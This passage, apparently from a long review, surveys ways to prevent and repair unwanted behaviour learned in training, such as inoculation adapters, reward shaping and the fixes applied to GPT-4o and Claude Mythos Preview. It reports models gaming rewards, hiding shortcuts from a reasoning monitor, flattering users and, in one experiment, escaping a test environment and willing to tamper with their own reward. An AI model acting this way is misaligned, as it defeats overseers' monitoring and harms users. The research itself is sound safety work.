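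Another option is to raise the average reward for honest work. When the researchers added easier problems, the model's starting success rate rose from 20% to 49%, which raises the average honest reward in the example from 1.10 to 1.97. With these problems added, 60% of unmonitored runs learned to cheat, compared with all of them on the hard problems, and those that did started about 70 steps later. Cheating still earned a reward of 3.5, so the easier problems reduced the incentive to cheat but didn't remove it.

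The medical setting rewards flattery. Each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with the physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient, so a model that always agrees with the patient averages 0.75. An honest model whose mistakes earn nothing scores higher only if it is right more than three quarters of the time. Removing the half point would lower the average for constant agreement only to 0.5, because patients are right half the time.

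A simple probe penalty did not reduce flattery in this setting. The researchers then used a more sensitive threshold, easier questions, and screening in place of the penalty. Flattery fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and performance fell by 1.2 points. A judge with similar improvements reduced flattery by 23.2 points without reducing performance. In a third task, writing biographies, the reward for detail encouraged the model to invent facts. The improved judge reduced invention by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of inventions in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

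How a developer applies a concept score also matters. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of answers that score high for shortcuts with cutting their reward by a percentage. Suppose a cheat gets a reward of 3.5 and a failed honest attempt, wrongly scored as a cheat, gets 0.5. Subtracting 1 leaves 2.5 and −0.5, which still rewards the cheat and penalizes the honest attempt. Cutting both by 80% leaves 0.7 and 0.1, so most of the reduction falls on the cheat. The percentage cut worked better in the experiments. Both methods reduced cheating more reliably than suppressing the shortcut feature while the model wrote its training answers. Both also restored much of the lost programming ability in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

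### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in it they often mention a shortcut they are about to take. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally depended on this reasoning and changed how the cheating looked. The run did not contribute to any released model.

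According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

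The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts and losing the reward they brought, or by no longer mentioning them and keeping that reward. In Hochberg's framing, concealment took almost no effort, since the model only had to leave out a few words. Repairing the grader would have removed the reward for the shortcut, leaving the model no reason to change how it described its work.

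Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only while the model has no incentive to disguise it.

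### Confining the lesson to removable weights

In October 2026, Anthropic published GRAFT, a method that uses a monitor without giving the model a reason to evade it (Hu, Ward and colleagues, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, 2026). MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026), which appeared a day later, is almost certainly about this research.

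When the monitor flags an answer as a cheat, the resulting update can change only one designated adapter (a small set of added weights), which the developer deletes after training. A flagged cheat keeps its full reward (3.5 points in the coding example), so training would not favor cheats that escape detection.

The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports that one model cheated with trivial tests in up to 38% of its attempts before the researchers deleted the adapter. After the deletion, all types of cheating fell to nearly zero, including types the monitor could not detect, and the model did better on its intended tasks than it had before training. In the same comparison, penalties and screening eliminated most detectable cheating but left high rates of undetectable cheating.

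The undetected cheats probably had little effect on the remaining weights for the same reason that inoculation works. Once the designated adapter makes the model cheat, the other weights have less to learn from cheats the monitor misses. This requires detected and undetected cheats to have enough in common for one adapter to produce both. The adapter's effect sometimes extended to kinds of cheating in other tasks. The researchers tested only small models and simple monitors, and six of the environments were toy tasks for a model with 135 million parameters. A larger model might learn separate ways to cheat, and the monitor would then have to recognize at least some examples of each.

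## Experiments that compare the remedies directly

Most experiments test one or two remedies, often on a small dataset built to teach a single fault. Two studies from June 2026 compare several under the same conditions. Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested data filtering, inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping in a realistic preference-training run. Riché and colleagues, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, compared their inoculation adapters with four other methods on nine smaller training problems.

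### Four remedies in one training run

The Goodfire team worked mainly with Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models. The research institute Ai2 publishes Dolci along with the intermediate models and training recipes, so the team could change one component and measure the effect against an official model. For most experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers and then ran DPO on the pairs. They applied the remedies only to the DPO stage.

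DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model. Let y⁺ be the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, and let

Δ = log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))

This is how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer. The ordinary loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). To shape the reward, the team scored both answers for the unwanted concept and added the difference:

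loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

At the optimum this has the same effect as subtracting λs from the reward, so it removes a factor from the tilt. It also changes each pair's weight in the training update, which is proportional to one minus the σ term. At the start Δ is zero and an ordinary pair has a weight of 0.5. If the preferred answer shows more of the unwanted concept and the added term is 2, the weight falls to 0.12. Inoculation prompts worked in a similar way in the formatting experiment. Only the model in training received the prompt, so it started out giving answers in the unwanted style a higher probability than the frozen copy did, and it had less to learn from them.

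The team also predicted what the pairs would teach before training on them. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) presents this approach for a wider audience. They sorted SAE units that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, and sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by the content of their answers. For each combination of cluster and group, they checked whether the units were active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, relative to the rest of the data. This baseline is needed because preferred answers may be longer, which would make almost every unit look favored.

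These predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each cluster's activity changed after DPO. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The team measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the figures don't measure how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar prompts.

### Traits planted in 5% of the data

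To test the remedies against a known cause, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits, one at a time: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations. They rewrote about 5% of the example answers to show the trait and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which the preferred answer had the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. They changed the example answers as well as the preference pairs because DPO cannot easily strengthen a behavior that the model almost never produces.

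After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping all reduced the planted traits substantially. Token filtering worked less well on broad traits such as formality, because a filter can find the word "goblin" but formality affects every sentence and doesn't depend on a small set of words. The team did not test removing whole examples, since deleting the planted pairs would have recreated the ordinary training data.

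This was a favorable test for the remedies because the researchers knew what they had planted, and their vectors separated answers with the trait from neutral answers almost perfectly. The faults already present in Dolci were harder to isolate.

### Formatting habits

DPO on Dolci makes Llama use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. These habits are useful for comparing remedies because a program can count them without a language model judge. The team targeted one habit at a time but measured all five each time. They scored each remedy by how much of DPO's increase it undid. For example, if bold text rose from 20% of answers to 60%, a remedy that brought it down to 30% would score 75%.

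Token filtering and reward shaping did best overall and mostly preserved accuracy on OLMES, a collection of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tests. Results depended heavily on the choice of detector, and the options tested included SAE units, difference-of-means vectors and two kinds of probe.

Every method also changed habits it did not target. When the researchers used a linear probe for bold text to choose which tokens to filter, the model also used fewer emojis and tables. The probe had evidently learned to detect decorated text in general, although the researchers had trained each probe to distinguish its target from one of the other styles. Inoculation prompts had off-target effects even though each one told the model to use a single style and add no other formatting.

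SAE units were more selective but removed less of the targeted habit, probably because an SAE splits a broad concept into narrow ones, such as bold text in web formatting and bold text in mathematical documents. The team used one unit per style, which would have caught only some cases. A developer who wants plainer answers overall may welcome the broader effect of the less selective method, but one who wants fewer emojis and the same number of tables would not.

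### Refusals of harmful requests

DPO on Dolci also weakened refusals. In one example Goodfire gives from the data, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks a rogue AI character to find a dealer in an illegal substance. The preferred answer plays along, and the rejected answer refuses.

The team tested remedies for this on four models. For the largest, Tulu 3 70B, they used a different preference dataset of 337,000 pairs. They computed a refusal direction from each model before DPO and used it to score every answer. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score most exceeded the preferred answer's. Reward shaping used a negative λ to strengthen refusal. With λ = −2, a pair influences training with a strength of 0.12 if its preferred answer scores one unit lower on refusal than the rejected one, and 0.88 if it scores one unit higher. Shaping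 therefore weakens pairs that favor compliance and amplifies pairs that favor refusal, whereas filtering can only delete pairs that favor compliance.

In each cell below, the first number is the average percentage of harmful answers across several safety tests, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests the model answered.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
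| Before DPO | 15.7 / 89 | 12.0 / 90 | 9.0 / 90 | 7.4 / 88 |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7 / 99 | 13.2 / 98 | 14.3 / 100 | 19.7 / 98 |
| Steering | 5.9 / 82 | 9.4 / 92 | 11.6 / 100 | 17.9 / 98 |
| Data filtering | 15.6 / 96 | 5.8 / 93 | 5.1 / 98 | 5.0 / 94 |
| Reward shaping | 4.0 / 84 | 1.4 / 80 | 3.4 / 96 | 0.3 / 86 |

Reward shaping gave the fewest harmful answers on all four models, and Bhalla and colleagues rate it the most consistent method. However, it made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than they had before DPO, and OLMo 3 7B refused one in five. Filtering left more harmful answers but caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests. On the OLMo and Tulu models, it reduced harmful answers to 5–6% while the models still answered 93–98% of harmless requests. A developer of a general assistant might reasonably prefer that result.

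Ordinary DPO raised accuracy on OLMES by 3 to 12 percentage points, and none of the remedies in the table differed from ordinary DPO by more than about one point. For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings for each remedy, so those results may slightly overstate how well the remedies work.

Reward shaping had an advantage here that it lacks in reinforcement learning. The team scored a fixed set of answers once, using the model as it was before DPO. This prevented the model from earning a better score by distorting the feature, as models did when a live probe supplied the penalty.

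The steering in the table differs from ordinary preventative steering. The researchers pushed the model away from refusal while it trained on preferred answers, expecting it to compensate by learning more refusal. This worked on the 8-billion-parameter model but had almost no effect on the largest. It also damaged the refusal direction, which had less effect on the model's behavior afterwards, even when recomputed. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers then applied the vector to the rejected answers, so that the vector, rather than a change in the weights, would account for the data's bias against refusing. Harmful answers fell to 8.8%, about half the rate with the first version, and the model still answered 99% of harmless requests.

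Inoculation prompting is missing from the table because the team could not get consistent improvements from it, and often got none. They report no figures for these attempts, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the choice of prompts was at fault. The result is still somewhat informative, since the same team had made inoculation work on planted traits.

### Habits tied to particular prompts

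The SAE analysis also found four faults that appear only with certain prompts. The trained model praised users for confused ideas about physics, recognized well-known benchmarks from a description, wrote an unpleasant genre of fan fiction, and invented web links when people asked for help with sensitive topics. In one physics pair, the preferred answer calls the user's complaint "profoundly valid" before explaining what a photon is, while the rejected answer starts with a definition.

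The team tried filtering or reward shaping on each fault and tested the results with 100 prompts. The last column, calculated from the team's figures, shows the share of DPO's increase that the best remedy removed.

| Fault and measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Best remedy | Increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's physics (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80, reward shaping | 44% |
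| Benchmarks recognized | 8% | 25% | 23%, reward shaping | 12% |
| Fan fiction tropes (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83, keyword filter | 7% |
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354, link filter | 15% |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was small. The model still invented almost ten times as many links as before DPO, even though the filter had removed 9,732 pairs whose preferred answers contained links. The drop in physics flattery was proportionally larger but too uncertain to rely on. With 100 prompts, the difference between recognizing 25 benchmarks and 23 means very little.

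Removing the obvious examples can fail, as it did with the fan fiction. These stories describe characters who relax by a pond and pass gas, which kills the fish. The team tried removing the whole cluster of such prompts (0.3% of the preference data) and, separately, every prompt containing one of the relevant keywords (0.1%). In both cases, DPO still increased the behavior about as much as it had with the full data.

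The earlier fine-tuning data contained a substantially larger cluster of these stories, so the model could already write them when DPO began. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that other preference pairs then strengthened the habit by rewarding something related to it, which is the covariance effect that Shapira and colleagues describe. The related behavior might be writing fan fiction in general, or simply complying, since the rejected answers in this cluster were polite refusals and other parts of Dolci also rank compliance above refusal. Filtering the stories out of both training stages would test the explanation.

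A remedy also needs enough data relevant to the behavior. On a suite of 15 sycophancy tests, DPO barely changed the average score. Reward shaping brought it back to about the level before DPO, and larger shaping weights (λ) lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. When the team instead used shaping to make the model more playful, a trait they could measure cleanly in the preference data, playfulness rose steadily with λ and accuracy fell roughly in proportion.

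Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers far more often after DPO. Their finding may be consistent with the small change in average sycophancy, because they measured one kind of sycophancy in a different model, and an average over 15 tests can change little even when the score on one of them rises sharply.

### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter. They train it on examples that show only the unwanted trait, then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which shows both the unwanted trait and the wanted one. They then discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

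If a layer normally multiplies its input **x** by the weight matrix **W**, then during the second stage it computes

**Wx** + **B**₁**A**₁**x** + **B**₂**A**₂**x**

The middle term is the frozen inoculation adapter, and training changes only **A**₂ and **B**₂. The adapter's contribution depends on **x**, unlike the fixed vector in preventative steering, so it can represent behavior that no single direction captures.

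The wanted trait can suffer because the model learns it only in the presence of the unwanted one. To reduce this dependence, a gated version weakens the inoculation adapter where it isn't needed:

**B**₁(**g**(**x**) ⊙ **A**₁**x**)

Here **g**(**x**) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the adapter's 32 components, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The gates start at 0.5 and learn 30 times faster than the second adapter. A third version, with complementary gates, also multiplies the second adapter's components by 1 − **g**(**x**), so one adapter strengthens as the other weakens.

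Two control experiments support the idea that the adapter works by supplying the trait. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection but also weakened the wanted trait. Riché and Warncke found a similar effect with unrelated prompts in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. The adapter's training examples did not have to resemble the real data, since adapters trained on general conversations worked about as well as those trained on the same questions as the main task.

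### Nine training problems

The researchers compared the three adapter versions with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and KL regularization on these problems:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical vocabulary | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
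| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, not trained as an assistant | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

Both traits in each pair have to carry over to new prompts. To average across problems, the researchers put the scores on a common scale, where 0 is a trait's level before training. A score of 1 is the level after training on clean data for the wanted trait, and the level after training on the mixed data without a defense for the unwanted trait.

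On average, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. With complementary gates, the model learned the wanted trait about as well as with no defense and suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as with preventative steering. CAFT did worse than these methods, and KL regularization did worst.

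The ranking is much less certain than the averages suggest. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and results varied strongly from one problem to the next. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* (2026), the team's own summary, states that the data cannot establish how much better the adapters are than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. It also states that the team designed three of the nine problems to be hard for inoculation prompting. With only nine problems, those three have a large influence on the average. Because the team tested every method on the same problems, comparing the methods within each problem would be a more sensitive test than checking whether the intervals for their averages overlap.

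The tuning partly favored the competing methods. On the four misalignment problems, the researchers used the best of three versions of inoculation prompting and of preventative steering, but trained only one adapter per problem. However, they steered only one layer, which has given weak protection against openly bad data in other experiments. They also took CAFT's unwanted directions from the inoculation adapter and had a language model interpret them, so the comparison does not reproduce CAFT exactly.

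The adapters have a clearer advantage when a prompt cannot produce the unwanted trait. In the cipher problem, Llama trained on 50,000 French answers encoded by shifting the first letter of each word 7 places, the second 8 places, and so on. Without a defense, it began to learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this, because no instruction could make the original model write in the cipher. With any of the three adapter versions, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though this training data contained no unencoded French. The adapters also worked well against hate speech, which the original model refused to produce on request. They were the only methods that even partly suppressed sycophancy in Gemma.

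The plain and gated adapters produced text at least about as coherent as training on clean data did, so the suppression did not come from incoherent writing. Complementary gates, however, lowered coherence in three of the nine problems.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

The inoculation adapter is absent when people use the model, so no prompt can reproduce the exact condition the model was trained in. Riché and colleagues tested whether this prevents unintended triggers on three of the nine problems, using system prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. Some prompts negated the inoculation prompt, some copied its structure or shared its keywords, and some mentioned the subject of the training data.

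After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt could bring the unwanted trait back. After training with the plain adapter, the researchers found no triggers that the original model lacked. The gated version had a few weak ones in one problem. Complementary gates left clear triggers in two problems, though weaker than those left by inoculation prompting. The versions that keep more of the wanted trait therefore protect less against the unwanted one.

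The researchers chose these three problems because inoculation prompting creates triggers in them, so the results exaggerate how often the two methods would differ. When the team tested two more problems, inoculation prompting created clear new triggers in only one. The comparison also used ordinary inoculation prompting. The stratified form that Dymkiewicz and colleagues developed later leaves fewer triggers, which may narrow the gap.

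Handwritten prompts can miss triggers that nobody has thought of. So for two of the problems, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an automated auditor. It held 20 conversations with each of several models, looking for prompts that drew out harmful behavior. The team then pooled the 50 most effective prompts from each model and ran them all on every model. On these prompts, models trained with plain or gated adapters were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers consider this weak evidence that no triggers remain.

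A direct instruction to show the unwanted trait also often worked better after adapter training than after training on clean data, perhaps because any fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens refusals. The team has not tested adapters in reinforcement learning, but expects them to distort the answers the model tries out, as an inoculation prompt can.

### Comparisons with post-hoc suppression

Neither study tested suppressing features after training as a remedy. Bhalla and colleagues steered their finished models, but only to measure how training had changed the refusal direction.

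Most existing comparisons test suppression against another use of the same feature. Anthropic's researchers compared subtracting a persona vector with adding it during training, Nadaf compared projection during training with projection afterwards, and the *BLOCK-EM* experiments included steering the finished model. In all three, a remedy applied during training worked better. *From Rebound to Remedy* compared changes to the reward with feature suppression, but applied the suppression while the model wrote its training answers.

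None of these experiments compares suppression in a finished model with data filtering or reward shaping on the same fault. The case for preferring those two remedies to suppression therefore rests on separate experiments with different models, data and tests. The table below lists what each remedy requires and some of the main results. Its percentages also come from separate experiments, so readers can't use them to rank the remedies.

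| Remedy | What the developer needs to know | Suppression found | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Which examples or tokens teach the behavior | Harmful answers fell from 13–22% to 5–16% in Goodfire's four models | Accuracy within about a point of ordinary DPO | Other data can teach the same behavior, as with the fan fiction |
| Inoculation prompting | How to describe the trait in a prompt that produces it | 75–90% less emergent misalignment in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but no reliable gain on Goodfire's refusals | Can weaken wanted traits | Prompts that resemble the training context bring the trait back |
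| Inoculation adapters | Examples that show the unwanted trait alone | Strongest average suppression on nine problems, with wide intervals | The plain version loses some of the wanted trait | Gated versions leave some triggers |
| Preventative steering | A direction that produces the trait | 96.6% less emergent misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' tests | 14 points of accuracy on new facts | Reward collapsed in a reinforcement learning test |
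| Reward shaping | A score that tracks the unwanted concept | Harmful answers fell to 0.3–4% in Goodfire's four models | 4–18 points fewer harmless requests answered than after ordinary DPO | Changes related behaviors, and models can learn to evade a live score |
| Feature constraints during training | Which features carry the behavior | 93% less emergent misalignment with *BLOCK-EM* | About 4% of performance in the training domain | Misalignment returned with longer training |
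| Post-hoc suppression | Which features carry the behavior in the finished model | From 36% in Nadaf's test to almost all in one of OpenAI's | 56 points of accuracy on new facts | Weakened resistance to jailbreaks in Goyal and Daumé's tests |

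## Repairing deployed models when retraining is costly and the cause uncertain

When a company's product misbehaves, users are already affected, and often several changes could be responsible. Researchers comparing remedies, by contrast, can choose the fault, keep the training data and retrain as often as they like. OpenAI has described repairs to two released models, and Anthropic has described one to a model still in training. The companies acted within days in two of the three cases, but finding the cause was much harder.

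### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use for two days and decided on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

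OpenAI did not need to know the cause to take either step. It could roll back the update because it still had the old model, but doing so also undid whatever the update had improved. The rollback showed that the fault lay somewhere in the update, but not which part was responsible.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward makes a flattering answer worth 1 point less than a plain one, and each of three changes makes it worth 0.4 points more. The flattering answer is still 0.2 points behind with any two of the changes, but all three put it 0.2 points ahead, and training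 begins to favor it. In this example, testing each change alone would miss the problem, though removing any one of them would fix it.

A shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to change its training methods and system prompts. Ratings are a plausible cause, since people often like being agreed with. But OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have tested the explanation directly.

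The tests before release had mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery could do well on both. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, both of which are useful whichever change was at fault.

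### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI traced a less harmful habit much closer to its source. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company was not alarmed until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. It then noticed that the word appeared mainly in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style with instructions to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

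The instructions alone might have explained this, so OpenAI also examined the training. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. The company also found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only when those instructions were present.

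Later training probably spread the habit. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, as well as too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Once those examples existed, removing the reward would no longer have been enough to stop the habit.

In March 2026, about four months after first noticing the habit, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words, which took some judgment because most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 then fell, but OpenAI attributes this to retiring the personality, so the drop does not show that the changes to training worked.

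GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of its coding product, Codex, and published a command that users could run to remove it. The evidence for the cause is much better than in the sycophancy case, because the usage figures, reward scores and training records all agree. Training a version of the model without the Nerdy reward would have settled whether that reward was the cause, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

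### Three days of training discarded

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that in February 2026 the company caught a problem in Claude Mythos Preview before release and discarded three days of reinforcement learning. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

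Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits, changed the training environments (the tasks and the programs that run and grade them), and resumed training. Without those changes, the earlier copy would probably have learned the same habits again. The source of the notes was fairly easy to guess, since some environments mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic gives no figures for either habit after the restart.

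By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Each flagged environment could return only after someone had fixed it. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed flags as false positives and left flawed environments in training.

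Anthropic later tested whether such environments could cause serious misbehavior. During cybersecurity tests that summer, Claude models had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems, and the company suspected that cheating in training had contributed. It trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models went nearly as far.

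The experiment shows that exploitable environments can produce this kind of behavior. It is weaker evidence about the summer's incidents, because the released models were trained on a mixture in which Anthropic had tried to remove such faults. Anthropic calls the connection a hypothesis and does not consider cheating in training the only cause.

### What a repair costs

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about

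6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² operations

A filter only has to make predictions, so one pass over the same data with a 100-million-parameter classifier takes about

2 × 10⁸ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁰ operations

The table compares these figures with two repairs that need less computation. If the model's activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, as assumed in the last row, projecting out one direction at one layer takes about 16,000 operations per token.

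| Operation | Arithmetic operations | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | 100% |
| Filtering those tokens once | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.4% |
| Repeating a later stage with 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.01% |
| Projecting out a direction while the model processes 1 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.00003% |

If the pretraining data caused the misbehavior, retraining accounts for almost all the computation a repair needs. If a short fine-tuning stage caused it, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only that stage. Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token because the model also has to write the answers, but it too can restart from a saved copy, as it did for Mythos Preview. These figures exclude the staff time needed to test a new model before release.

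Steering adds about a millionth to the computation the model already does for each token, which is trivial compared with retraining, even over trillions of tokens. But steering has to run for as long as people use the model, its side effects on refusals and knowledge last just as long, and a new version of the model may need a new vector. OpenAI's instruction about goblins also has to stay in place, because the habit remains in the weights and returns if anyone deletes the instruction.

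### When the diagnosis is wrong

A mistaken diagnosis can waste an entire training run. If the developer in the example has an even chance of being right about the pretraining data, the expected waste is 2.4 × 10²² operations, equal to 120 passes of the filter. The developer may also lose useful data or a useful reward while the misbehavior continues. Data attribution can narrow the search, but the developer still has to test the suspected cause by training.

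In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied this problem through three traits of a Gemini model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Filtering out examples that show a trait often works surprisingly poorly, so they compared Gemini's training with that of OLMo, an open model.

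For date confusion and blackmail, the main cause was the teacher model that had written the example answers, as in Blank and colleagues' work on sycophancy. The researchers found small sets of prompts for which using a different teacher's answers removed the behavior, but deleting the prompts from the training data did not. A developer who tried only deletion would have concluded that those prompts were irrelevant. The results differ possibly because deletion leaves the teacher's influence in all the other examples, while new answers teach something else. Changing the teacher had less effect on negative emotion. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples, or which of their properties, transmit the traits despite filtering.

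### Measuring what training strengthens

Developers would have to guess less if they could measure what strengthens a trait during training. On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo, an AI safety organization, developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they tested it across training pipelines and models. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about why a trait spreads with quantities that researchers can compare, and so help developers repair the root cause.

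A separate study from the University of Cambridge shows how a calculation of this general kind can work. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let s(y) be 1 if answer y shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and let T be the average of s over the model's answers. Let ω(y) be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

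change in T = Cov(ω, s)

Shapira and colleagues derived this relation for a fully trained model. Here it is applied to a single step of any kind of training. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers, and one step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.975. The average of ω is 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 1, as it must be. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.02, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 22%.

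If s measures an internal feature instead of the text, the equation needs a second term, because changing the weights can change s even when the answer stays the same. Soubki and colleagues avoided that term in their experiment on internal features by training only the layers after the one they measured.

Researchers tested the equation on sycophancy by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers. They measured sycophancy by how much changing a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers toward it. The sum of the estimated covariances over 100 training steps closely matched the measured change in sycophancy. The model was tiny by current standards, and a developer has to know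 which trait to score before making the estimate.

The covariance gives the size of the change without identifying its source. Under the tilt formula, however, a small step makes ω approximately 1 + (r − average r)/β, so a reward with two parts gives

change in T ≈ Cov(r₁, s)/β + Cov(r₂, s)/β

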